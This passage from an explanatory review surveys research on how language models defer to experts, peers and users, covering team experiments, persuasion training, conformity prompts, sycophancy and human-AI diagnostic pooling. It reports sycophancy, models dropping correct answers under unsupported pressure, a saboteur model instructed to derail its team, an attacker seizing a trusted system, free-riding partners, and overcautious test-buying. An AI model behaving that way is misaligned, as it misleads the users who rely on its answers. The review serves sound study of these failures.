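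These correlations are weak evidence about causes. The expert was the most accurate member by design, so anything that moved a team towards the expert's ranking was likely to reduce the shortfall. A team whose members start far from the expert also has more to argue about, which would produce both more compromises and a larger error. The 30 conversations on each task came from three mixtures of models, which may differ in style and accuracy. The prompt that told teams to copy the expert is better evidence, because the researchers used it to change how much the members yielded, and the error fell.

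Pappu and colleagues suspect that models tend to compromise because their training rewards being agreeable. They did not compare these models with versions without that training, so both this explanation and the idea that different training would fix the problem remain guesses.

### Replacing one's own view or adding to it

The labels rest on a philosophical distinction. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the directives of a legitimate authority replace a person's own reasons for acting. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief, arguing that someone who recognises an expert should adopt the expert's belief and set aside their own reasons. Jennifer Lackey and others instead treat the expert's opinion as a piece of evidence, possibly very strong, to weigh with everything else the person knows.

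The best argument for replacing one's own answer with an expert's is the expert's better track record. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a layperson 60%, with independent errors, on yes-no questions. If the layperson always adopts the expert's answer, the layperson is right 90% of the time. If the layperson sticks to their own view in a random half of their disagreements, their accuracy drops to 75%. Overruling the expert improves accuracy only if the layperson can tell which disagreements they are right about, and people who know less are usually bad at that. The expert has often considered the layperson's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice.

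Even a good expert sometimes says something that a layperson has excellent reason to reject. If a doctor prescribes ten times the dose printed on the packet, the patient should not ignore the printed dose. Someone who thinks an expert's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons can answer that such a mistake shows the doctor is not an authority on this question, but the patient can only reach that conclusion by using their own reasons.

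Weighing also works better for many numerical estimates. In the earlier pair with error variances of 1 and 4, the best weighted average was more accurate than the better member's estimate alone. The weights don't have to be exact, since *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* finds that weighing opinions beats plain averaging, and beats choosing one opinion by even more, over a sizeable range of ability differences and errors in the weights.

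The two views often lead to the same answer. On a yes-no question, a layperson who is right 60% of the time and correctly weighs the opinion of an expert who is right 90% of the time will side with the expert, unless the layperson has special knowledge of that question. The views lead to different answers when answers are a matter of degree, when the layperson knows something the expert doesn't, or when it is uncertain who the expert is.

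None of these conditions applied much to the survival-task teams that were told who their single expert was. The answers were a matter of degree, but the expert had the official reasoning for every item, and the others had only general knowledge that the expert shared. Someone who weighed all the evidence well would have relied almost entirely on the expert. The teams' shortfall is a failure by both standards, so it isn't evidence that replacement is the better rule.

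The labels also make the comparison harder because they count splitting the difference as weighing evidence. Lackey's view gives no reason to move a heating unit to eighth place after accepting the arguments against it. No label covers a member that changes its mind because the expert's reasoning convinced it, which is the ideal outcome of weighing evidence. A fairer test would give the other members facts the expert lacks and see whether teams did better by copying the expert or by correcting it.

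Later work shows that a team can do worse by copying its best member than by collaborating. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had teams of three models work out procedures for collaborating from a few practice problems. On five mathematics and physics tests, one such team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its best member and 59.0% for a perfect selector, which would choose a correct answer whenever any member had one. On one competition problem, all three models started with wrong answers. OpenAI's o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. If the others had adopted o3-mini's answer, the team would have been wrong.

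The team had more chances than the picker because it ran up to ten conversations per problem and a judge chose among the results. Extra computation explains only part of the gain, since the strongest model averaged 58.7% when it followed the same procedures alone with a similar amount of computation. Some of the procedures also treated members unequally. In one, DeepSeek provided alternative solutions, which sometimes caught overlooked cases and sometimes contained errors, but only the other two members checked them.

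On three tests of knowledge and logic, a different team scored 72.8%, below the perfect picker's 79.6%. At least one of the team's conversations produced a right answer on 87.9% of the questions, but the judge often failed to choose it. Across eight tests, the teams' advantage over their best member was largest where outside models could most easily tell good solutions from bad ones. This suggests, roughly, that members can weigh an expert's reasoning when they are able to check it, but have more reason to take the expert's word when they aren't.

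### Larger teams and a saboteur

Pappu and colleagues also tested ranking teams of two, four and eight members, each with one expert. Larger teams fell further short of their expert on all three tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was. The correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

Simple averaging would have this effect. If the other members all make the same mistake, the average lies halfway between the expert's answer and that mistake in a team of two, three-quarters of the way towards the mistake in a team of four, and seven-eighths of the way in a team of eight. Adding members with independent errors would be less harmful because some of them would cancel, but these teams consisted of copies of one or two models. If everyone had copied the expert, the size of the team would not have mattered.

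The same averaging should also limit the influence of a bad member. Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one member the worst possible ranking and telling it to make the team do badly. No other member had expert information. The teams' errors rose very little on both survival tasks. The researchers see a trade-off, since the averaging that wastes an expert's knowledge also protects the team from manipulation.

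The evidence for a protective effect is weak. Each condition had only three runs, and the researchers did not measure how often the other members compromised with the saboteur. Those members may have ignored it, since it had only one vote and its ranking made no sense. Nobody had labeled the saboteur an expert, either. A team could follow a member with a good record and still ignore a stranger, so deferring to experts conflicts with resisting saboteurs only if a saboteur can acquire the expert's label.

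*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its models used their peers' records to judge which one was reliable before they answered. They did much better when they identified the reliable one. When the researchers made that peer answer wrongly, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models still rejected some of its wrong answers.

How much this risk matters depends on how often it arises. In the example with one system at 90% accuracy and two at 60%, following the strong system gives 90% and voting gives 79.2%. If an attacker takes over the strong system and makes it always wrong, following it gives 0%, while voting gives 36%, the chance that both weak systems are right. Following the strong system is still more accurate on average if the attacker controls it less than about 23% of the time. Developers who care more about the worst case than the average might still prefer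 the vote.

### Are human teams better at this?

Pappu and colleagues contrast their model teams with human teams, which they say reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. They base this on studies from the 1980s and 2002 and did not test human teams. *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* cites other studies in which groups did better when they correctly identified their more expert members and deferred to them, but notes that identifying them is not easy.

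Other research makes the contrast less sharp, because it found people behaving much like the language models. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, describes an "equality bias", a tendency of small groups to give everyone's opinion the same weight, perhaps to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. In Denmark, Iran and China, people who made decisions with a partner gave the two opinions nearly equal weight even when feedback showed that one partner was more competent, and even when they could earn money by being accurate together.

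People also tend to move too little towards a single adviser. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which they moved 39% of the way on average. If someone with an error variance of 4 moved that far towards an independent adviser with an error variance of 1, the result would have an error variance of 1.64, worse than copying the adviser. People may move further when they know an adviser is much better. In Mooers and colleagues' voting experiments, people erred the other way and gave the experts too many votes.

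Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared people and models more directly. They took 500 online chats in which small groups of people solved a logic puzzle about cards, and had groups of three language models solve variants of it in a similar chat. No group was told which member was best. The human groups improved more on average than most of the model groups, but their members' average final score was more often below the best member's initial score. This happened in 47.8% of the human groups and in 22% to 41% of the model groups, depending on the models.

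The models followed majorities more than the people did and settled on an answer sooner. Calling one model a teacher and the others students did not make the teacher dominate, and it sometimes led the teacher to abandon a correct initial answer. In another test, a facilitator told the models how each member's current answer scored on a five-point scale. These scores were accurate and updated with every change of answer, so they gave the models more information than a label naming the expert would. They still brought the groups only modestly closer to their best member's performance.

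## Training a model to yield, to resist, or to do both

Expert labels and prompts raised the accuracy of model teams only part of the way to that of their best member, and did not change the readiness to defer that each model had acquired in training. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) changed that readiness directly by training models to accept other models' answers, to resist them, or to do whichever was appropriate. They then paired a trained model with a weaker one.

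The training data came from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, and then they took turns as persuader and persuadee. At every turn the researchers generated several replies. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility, while the researchers told the persuadee to be accepting or resistant. Each reply started a new branch, so each question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

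A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. When a model had the right answer and its opponent argued for a wrong one, giving in scored nothing because the exchange ended with both models wrong. Holding out scored a point, and later right answers added more, so the two replies formed a training pair that favoured holding out. When the opponent had the right answer, the pair could favour giving in. Training then made the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

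The accept-only version was trained on pairs that favoured giving in, the resist-only version on pairs that favoured holding out, and the balanced version on equal numbers of each. In half of the test dialogues, the model had given a right answer and another model proposed a wrong one, while in the other half the model had been wrong and the other model proposed the right answer. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-70B over three runs.

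| Version | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model that always kept its answer would score 50% on this test, as would one that always switched, so the untrained model did only slightly better than either. Resist-only training did not even help the 70B model keep right answers, probably because in some runs it learned to refuse questions. The effect of resist-only training was clearer in the 8B model, which kept 54.7% of its right answers, up from 27.1%, but adopted only 19.4% of the right answers it was offered, down from 59.2%. Balanced training brought both figures to between 60% and 62%.

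The researchers also challenged the 70B model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which offers neither a reason nor another answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% before the challenge to 40.1% after it. With balanced training, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%.

The probabilities that the balanced 8B model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted almost perfectly whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The training seems to have taught the model to compare the two answers using its own judgment, so it can be selective only where it has some relevant knowledge.

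### A trained model with a weaker partner

In the team test, the 70B model discussed trivia questions with an untrained 8B model. Both answered alone before the discussion. The model that spoke first was therefore the first to read the other's answer and the first that could switch to it.

When neither model was trained, the result depended largely on which one went first. The team did well when the 8B model went first, but its accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the 70B model did. That gap equals 82.1% of the difference in accuracy between the two models working alone. Balanced training of the 70B model cut the gap to 17.8% of that difference and raised the team's accuracy, averaged over both orders, from 71.7% to about 74%. Accept-only training left the gap at 50.8%. Resist-only training made the 70B model less accurate than its partner and lowered the team's accuracy.

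Xu and colleagues found the opposite effect of order. Their teams did better when the strong model spoke first, probably because the first speaker in their setup had not yet read anyone else's answer.

On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, the untrained pair scored 78.5% when the 8B model spoke first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With balanced training, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. The 70B model alone scored between 73% and 75%, so discussion could beat the better member, even without training if the 8B model spoke first. Training made speaking order matter less but did not raise the pair's best score.

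Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only the strong member of each team, so their study does not show what happens when the weak member or both members are trained.

### What prompts trade away

Changing how a model responds to wrong peers also changes how it responds to right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures both responses in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Resistance is the share of right answers a model kept when four peers all gave the same wrong answer, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it replaced when all four gave the right one.

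Without any remedy, resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Receptivity rose across the same three benchmarks, from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%. The models relied on their peers most where they were least able to check an answer.

The study tested six prompts as remedies. Devil's Advocate adds a peer with a second wrong answer. With Empowered Persona, the model is encouraged to be confident and independent. With Reflection, it is asked to review its answer, and with Anchored Reconsideration, it is told to change its answer only for a reason it can name. The table gives the change in resistance, then in receptivity, in percentage points.

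| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

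The first five remedies require an immediate answer, and on each test they and the no-remedy condition fall close to a single downward line. Six points are not many for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative within almost every model. A model that must answer at once has only its first answer and its peers' answers to go on, and a unanimous group looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A prompt can change how much weight the model gives its peers, but it can't make the model follow them only when they are right.

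Letting the model reason before it answered was a partial exception. On 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, which weakens the evidence, although a rater who knew only their criterion sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

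In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning when small open models were asked only "Are you sure?". With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, so the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Tests that cut the reply short can therefore make a model look unable to benefit from a challenge.

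### When more resistance helps

Lee's break-even point for such challenges is the rate at which a model corrects its wrong answers, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which it abandons right ones. Challenging the model on every question improves accuracy if its initial accuracy is below that point. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% on a science test where its break-even point was 74.2%, and it lost 1.2 points, though a loss that small could be due to chance.

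With peers, the result also depends on how often they are right. Suppose a member starts right with probability a, and its peers are right with probability q, independently. Resistance matters when the member is right and the peers are wrong, which has probability a(1 − q). Receptivity matters in the reverse case, which has probability (1 − a)q. If a remedy adds r to resistance and takes c from receptivity, the member's accuracy changes by

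a(1 − q)r − (1 − a)qc.

The remedy therefore helps if

r / c > [q / (1 − q)] / [a / (1 − a)],

where the right-hand side is the peers' odds of being right divided by the member's own. On MMLU, Reflection gained 7.9 points of resistance for 15.3 of receptivity, a ratio of 0.52. It pays only for a member whose odds of being right are nearly twice its peers'. A member at 90% with peers at 60% would gain 1.9 points, while a member at 60% with peers at 90% would lose 5.0.

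Now give the same remedy to two members who hear only each other. Adding their two changes gives

(r − c) × the probability that exactly one of them is right.

The two models' reliabilities matter only through how often exactly one is right. Even if their errors are correlated, a uniform shift towards resistance raises the pair's average individual accuracy only if it adds more resistance than it removes receptivity. None of the five quick remedies did so on MMLU or GPQA, and only Question Distillation and Reflection did so on SimpleQA.

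For group accuracy, suppose that the two members must agree on a yes-no question. They revise at the same time, and if their answers still differ, they return to their first answers and try again. If one of them starts right, the pair settles on the right answer when that member holds firm and the other moves, and on the wrong answer when the opposite happens. With R for the right member's resistance and C for the wrong member's receptivity, the chance of settling on the right answer is

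RC / [RC + (1 − R)(1 − C)].

The table applies the average MMLU rates, with and without Reflection, to a member at 90% and a member at 60%.

| Who gets the remedy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.882 |
| Both | 0.873 |
| Only the strong member | 0.898 |
| Only the weak member | 0.846 |

Here the same prompt helps or harms the group depending on which member receives it, and giving it to both is slightly worse than giving it to neither. No arrangement reaches the 0.90 that the strong member scores alone. The rates come from models facing four peers that all agreed with each other. A single peer is less persuasive, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact values.

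### Can training avoid the trade-off?

Balanced training raised both resistance and receptivity in the 70B model, which the quick prompts did not. Later attempts had less consistent results. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on resisting alone or on a balanced mixture, then argued with it for three turns about MMLU-Pro knowledge questions and safety questions.

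| Training | Right answers dropped, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Right answers dropped, safety | Wrong answers corrected, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked very well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still dropped nearly three-quarters of its right answers. It may have learned to recognise safe answers without learning more facts. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions but stayed at about 37% on knowledge questions. If a model decides whether to switch by comparing how plausible the two answers seem, judging answers better should also help it choose when to yield.

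Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested pressure and evidence separately by having a user either insist on a wrong answer or supply a reference note supporting the right one. Ignoring the note is a worse failure than ignoring a peer's unsupported answer, because the note gives the model a reason to change. Training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure on a fact-checking test reduced its yielding by 32.9 points but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct itself when shown the evidence.

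Ma and colleagues then trained four models on both skills together. In 7 of 16 combinations of model and test, the two skills still did not improve together. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which had less to gain because it rarely yielded to pressure before training. The researchers also found that many of the same components inside the models drive both yielding and updating. Lee saw a related problem when adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it keep its answers. When the model had no room to reason, the adjustment cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%.

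### Training the whole team

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained all the models in a debate at the same time. Each model's reward depended on how likely its own answer was to be right and how good all the models' later answers were, so a model could increase its reward by helping its partners as well as by correcting its own answers.

The skill carried over to a different kind of task. Three copies of Phi-3, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, were trained on debates about whether one sentence follows from another. When they then debated school mathematics problems, the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 67.7% in the first round, when each copy answered independently, to 72.0% in the third. For untrained copies, it fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

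Park and colleagues also tried rewarding moves towards a correct majority and penalising moves away from one. Corrections became no more common, but the share of responses that abandoned a correct answer shared by the majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. Training the model only to imitate successful debates lowered second-round accuracy by 11 points compared with the untrained model.

They also trained two unequal pairs, Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 with Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B was the weaker member of its pair despite its size. They report that the pairs could do better than their members alone. Both members learned at the same time, so we can't tell from this result whether training the stronger or the weaker one mattered more.

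Some of the benefit of debate training may have little to do with deference. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gave identical training to every copy of a model in a team, and the final majority vote became more accurate for every model and test. But the copies' first answers, which they gave before reading anything from each other, also improved.

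Training partners together can also produce what Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, call free-riding. If effort lowers a model's reward and one partner's work is enough, the other can learn to leave the work to it, and then fail with a new partner that relies on its help. To prevent this, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues train each model as though its partner might behave somewhat worse than usual. A free-rider loses the most if its partner stops working, so it learns to contribute. They prove that, in a class of two-player games, enough of this caution rules out large differences in effort at equilibrium. Their tests with language models are still small and preliminary.

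### Learning whom to trust

None of this training teaches a model which of its peers are reliable. A model could infer that from their past behaviour, but it may draw the wrong conclusion. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) showed models a history in which peers had agreed with them more or less often. When those peers later gave a plausible wrong answer, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters kept 67.5% of its right answers if the peers had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0% if they had always agreed. The extra trust was misplaced, because the peers' past agreement had no bearing on whether their current answers were right.

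Song and colleagues then trained models on exchanges that included these histories. Training them to imitate correct responses raised the share of mistakes they fixed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered the share of right answers they kept by 16.3 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, largely avoided that loss, but its best version still averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% after hearing from peers.

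*Epistemic Context Learning* uses records of peers' accuracy instead. In its first experiments, one of two peers had answered five earlier questions correctly and the other had answered all five incorrectly. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with a reward only for correct answers, scored 86.5% on a mathematics test when it could read the peers' reasoning. But it still scored 81.1% when the researchers made the previously reliable peer wrong on the final question and the other peer right, so it had mostly ignored their records. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7%.

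The researchers therefore split the task in two. The model first saw only the records and earned a separate reward for naming the more reliable peer. It then saw the new question and the peers' answers. This raised its score to 100%, or from 73.0% to 81.1% when the peers gave answers without reasoning. The reliable peer was always right, so copying it would also have scored 100%. When the model saw everything at once, the extra reward instead lowered its score to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

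A harder test used four real models as peers, of which Gemini 3 Flash was by far the strongest. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B scored 55.0% after training alone and 42.5% when it saw only the peers' answers. With the peers' records and the separate reward, it scored 70.0%, still well below Gemini 3 Flash's 90.0% alone. When the peers explained their reasoning, the records no longer helped on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro they raised Qwen3-4B's score from 78.9% to about 85%, roughly the same as Gemini's. The two tests had only 40 and 90 questions respectively, so small differences mean little.

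Some recent models can already use such evidence well without special training. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they decided three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The scenarios stated the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, which real teams seldom know.

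Models often noticed evidence about a partner but responded too cautiously. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing was not worth the cost, often when no result could have changed its next decision. Giving models the exact probabilities of the partner's reliability corrected some mistakes but introduced new ones.

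## People and AI systems that defer to each other

An AI system that defers to its user makes the user's errors instead of its own. If users all defer to one system, they all make that system's errors instead. Whether it is better for the system or the users to defer depends on how many users there are.

Suppose that a system is right 85% of the time on yes-no questions, that each of its users is right 65% of the time, and that all their errors are independent. A single user gains 20 percentage points in accuracy by following the system. Five users who ignore it and take a majority vote are right 76% of the time, so they would also do better to follow it. Fifteen users who ignore it and vote are right 89% of the time, and following it would lower their accuracy to 85%. Voting and following the system are about equally accurate for a group of 11. This works the same way as the quiz-show captain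 example, except that the system doesn't vote.

The more reliable the system, the larger a group must be before its members do better by ignoring it. That takes 29 of these users if the system is right 95% of the time, and about 60 if it is right 99% of the time. Users who find the same questions hard may never match the system. If this gives their errors a correlation of 0.25, the accuracy of their vote levels off at about 73%, however many of them there are.

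### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to be sycophantic. On objective questions, the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If users state their own view, the model may acknowledge or ask about it, but it "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

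On a strict reading, the 2025 text makes the model keep its own answer whenever a user offers a contrary opinion without support. This reduces accuracy if the user is more reliable than the model, as a pharmacist might be on drug interactions. It helps a group of users, because the model's answer doesn't depend on theirs and so gives them one more judgement to combine with their own.

Models don't always follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, two months after OpenAI published this text. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used an AI grader to check OpenAI models' replies to 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Most of the document isn't about agreeing with users, so these overall scores don't show how often a model still defers to them.

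### How readily models give way

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They attributed the sentence to the user, to another person, or to a source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

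The models followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed third party, but they followed experts and reference works even more often. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The researchers stated an accuracy only for outside sources, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond when told the user's accuracy.

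It can be reasonable for a model to follow a source that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the source's answer is more likely to be correct whenever the source is right more often than the model. A model that scores 85% on such questions should therefore switch, unless it has a particular reason to be sure of its answer. In this experiment, however, every switch would be wrong, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Shapira and colleagues recognise this and argue for judging a change by the evidence the model had, whether or not the new answer was right. *BASIL* (2025) proposes such measures, comparing a model's shift towards the user's view with the shift that probability theory would justify. It also reports that training models to update as probability theory would justify reduced sycophancy.

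Shapira and colleagues sometimes told the models that the user would see the answer and could respond, and sometimes that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim changed the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call sycophancy may therefore be ordinary deference that gives too much weight to an unsupported opinion.

In another test, half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 adopted far fewer of the wrong suggestions than Sonnet 5, but also far fewer of the right ones.

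System prompts that warned models against sycophancy reduced it but also made the models less willing to follow trustworthy sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

### An agreeable system with several users

We can use the rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to estimate how an agreeable system affects a group. As before, the system is 85% accurate and each user is 65% accurate. Each user tells the system their answer, and when the system disagrees, it gives way a fixed share of the time, regardless of who is right. Each user then adopts the final answer the system gives them, and the users vote.

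| How often the system gives way when it disagrees | One user | Vote of 5 users | Vote of 15 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65% | 76% | 89% |
| 78% of the time | 69% | 82% | 90% |
| 21% of the time | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Never | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Users and system answer separately, then take a weighted vote | 85% | 87% | 93% |

With one or five users, a system that gives way 21% of the time does better than one that gives way 78% of the time. With 15 users, the system that gives way more often produces a more accurate vote, even though each user ends up right only 69% of the time, compared with 81% with the firmer system. Because it gives way so often, the users' answers stay different enough for the vote to correct individual mistakes.

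This isn't a good reason to make systems agreeable, because the method in the last row is at least as accurate for every group size. In that method, neither side hears the other before answering, and the system's vote counts as much as 2.8 users' votes, following the log-odds weights for independent voters. Users can still adopt the result afterwards, as in Skipper's remedy.

When a system tends to defer to its user, its agreement also becomes less informative. If the system answers independently and agrees with the user, their shared answer is right 91% of the time. That figure falls to 83% if the system switches to the user's answer in 21% of disagreements, and to 69% if it switches in 78% of them. The last figure is only four percentage points above the user's own accuracy of 65%, but a user who takes the agreement for an independent second opinion will be far more confident than 69% accuracy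 justifies.

Shapira and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions, with no human users and no votes, so they did not test the effect on a real group. The table also applies only if the system's reliability stays fixed, and that reliability may change if the system later learns from its users' answers.

### Pooling human and AI diagnoses

The largest test in which people and AI systems answered separately is reported in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models, covering 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. A physician could give one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model gave its five most likely diagnoses. The physicians and the models didn't see each other's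 answers, so neither group deferred to the other.

The researchers then combined the lists, giving a diagnosis a higher score if it ranked higher on a list and if the list's source had been accurate on a separate set of cases. They weighted each model separately but gave all physicians the same weight, because many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases.

Zöller and colleagues measured the accuracy of each contributor and of the combined lists. Adding a model to one or more physicians consistently improved accuracy, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. Adding one physician to any of the five models also improved accuracy, even though four of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

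Combining the five models without any physicians also worked well, generally matching or exceeding the accuracy of the best model alone. Adding a less accurate physician could improve even the best model's results, mainly because physicians and models made different mistakes. Two models were more likely to share a wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. Individual physicians failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those, depending on the model. The models failed to list it in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those. These figures imply that the best model listed the right diagnosis in about 66% of cases, and that either it or a physician did so in about 76%. With five physicians instead of one, the latter figure rises to about 85%.

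Those are upper limits, since a combined list has room for only five diagnoses. A list can also keep both answers when two members disagree, which makes pooling easier than on a yes-no question, where they have to drop one. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, sources seldom make the same wrong diagnosis, so a diagnosis that several of them share is likely to be right.

The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came out in 2023 and early 2024. Current models are much stronger, so a physician may now add less. Zöller and colleagues tested written cases that experts had selected, and they left open whether showing the combined list to the physician in charge would improve the final diagnosis.

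In a small comparison of pooling and deferring, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast events before and after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd. Seeing the median improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate. Deferring to a reliable group helped, but the models were worse than a fixed rule at deciding how far to move their forecasts.

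### Many forecasters with one assistant

People usually see an AI system's answer before they settle on their own. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested whether this makes a crowd's forecasts worse. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights or the dollar-rouble exchange rate. All of them could consult a chatbot while they worked, so there was no record of what they would have forecast without it.

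One group used GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group used the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the group error is based on the median forecast for each question.

| Assistant | Individual error | Group error | Individual error without the Bitcoin question | Group error without the Bitcoin question |
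|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker chatbot, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Expert instructions | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Both versions of GPT-4-Turbo made individuals more accurate, but their effect on the group depends on whether the results include a question about Bitcoin's hash rate. The hash rate measures the network's computing power, and many participants may have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The group with the biased assistant did best when that question was included. When it was excluded, individuals with the biased assistant had 30% less error than individuals in the control group, but their error as a group was nearly twice the control group's.

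Shared advice from a biased assistant could easily make the average individual more accurate while biasing the group's median. The advice may save people from wild guesses, but these do little harm to a median when they fall in both directions. A bias that everyone shares moves the median. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea by 471%, compared with 20% for the version with expert instructions.

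The evidence is still limited, because with six questions, a single question can reverse the outcome. The researchers left out the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, and they conclude only that AI assistance did not consistently make the crowd less accurate. Their description of the group measure is also ambiguous. It could mean the median of people's errors, when group accuracy is the error of the median forecast.

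### Many novices with one diagnostic system

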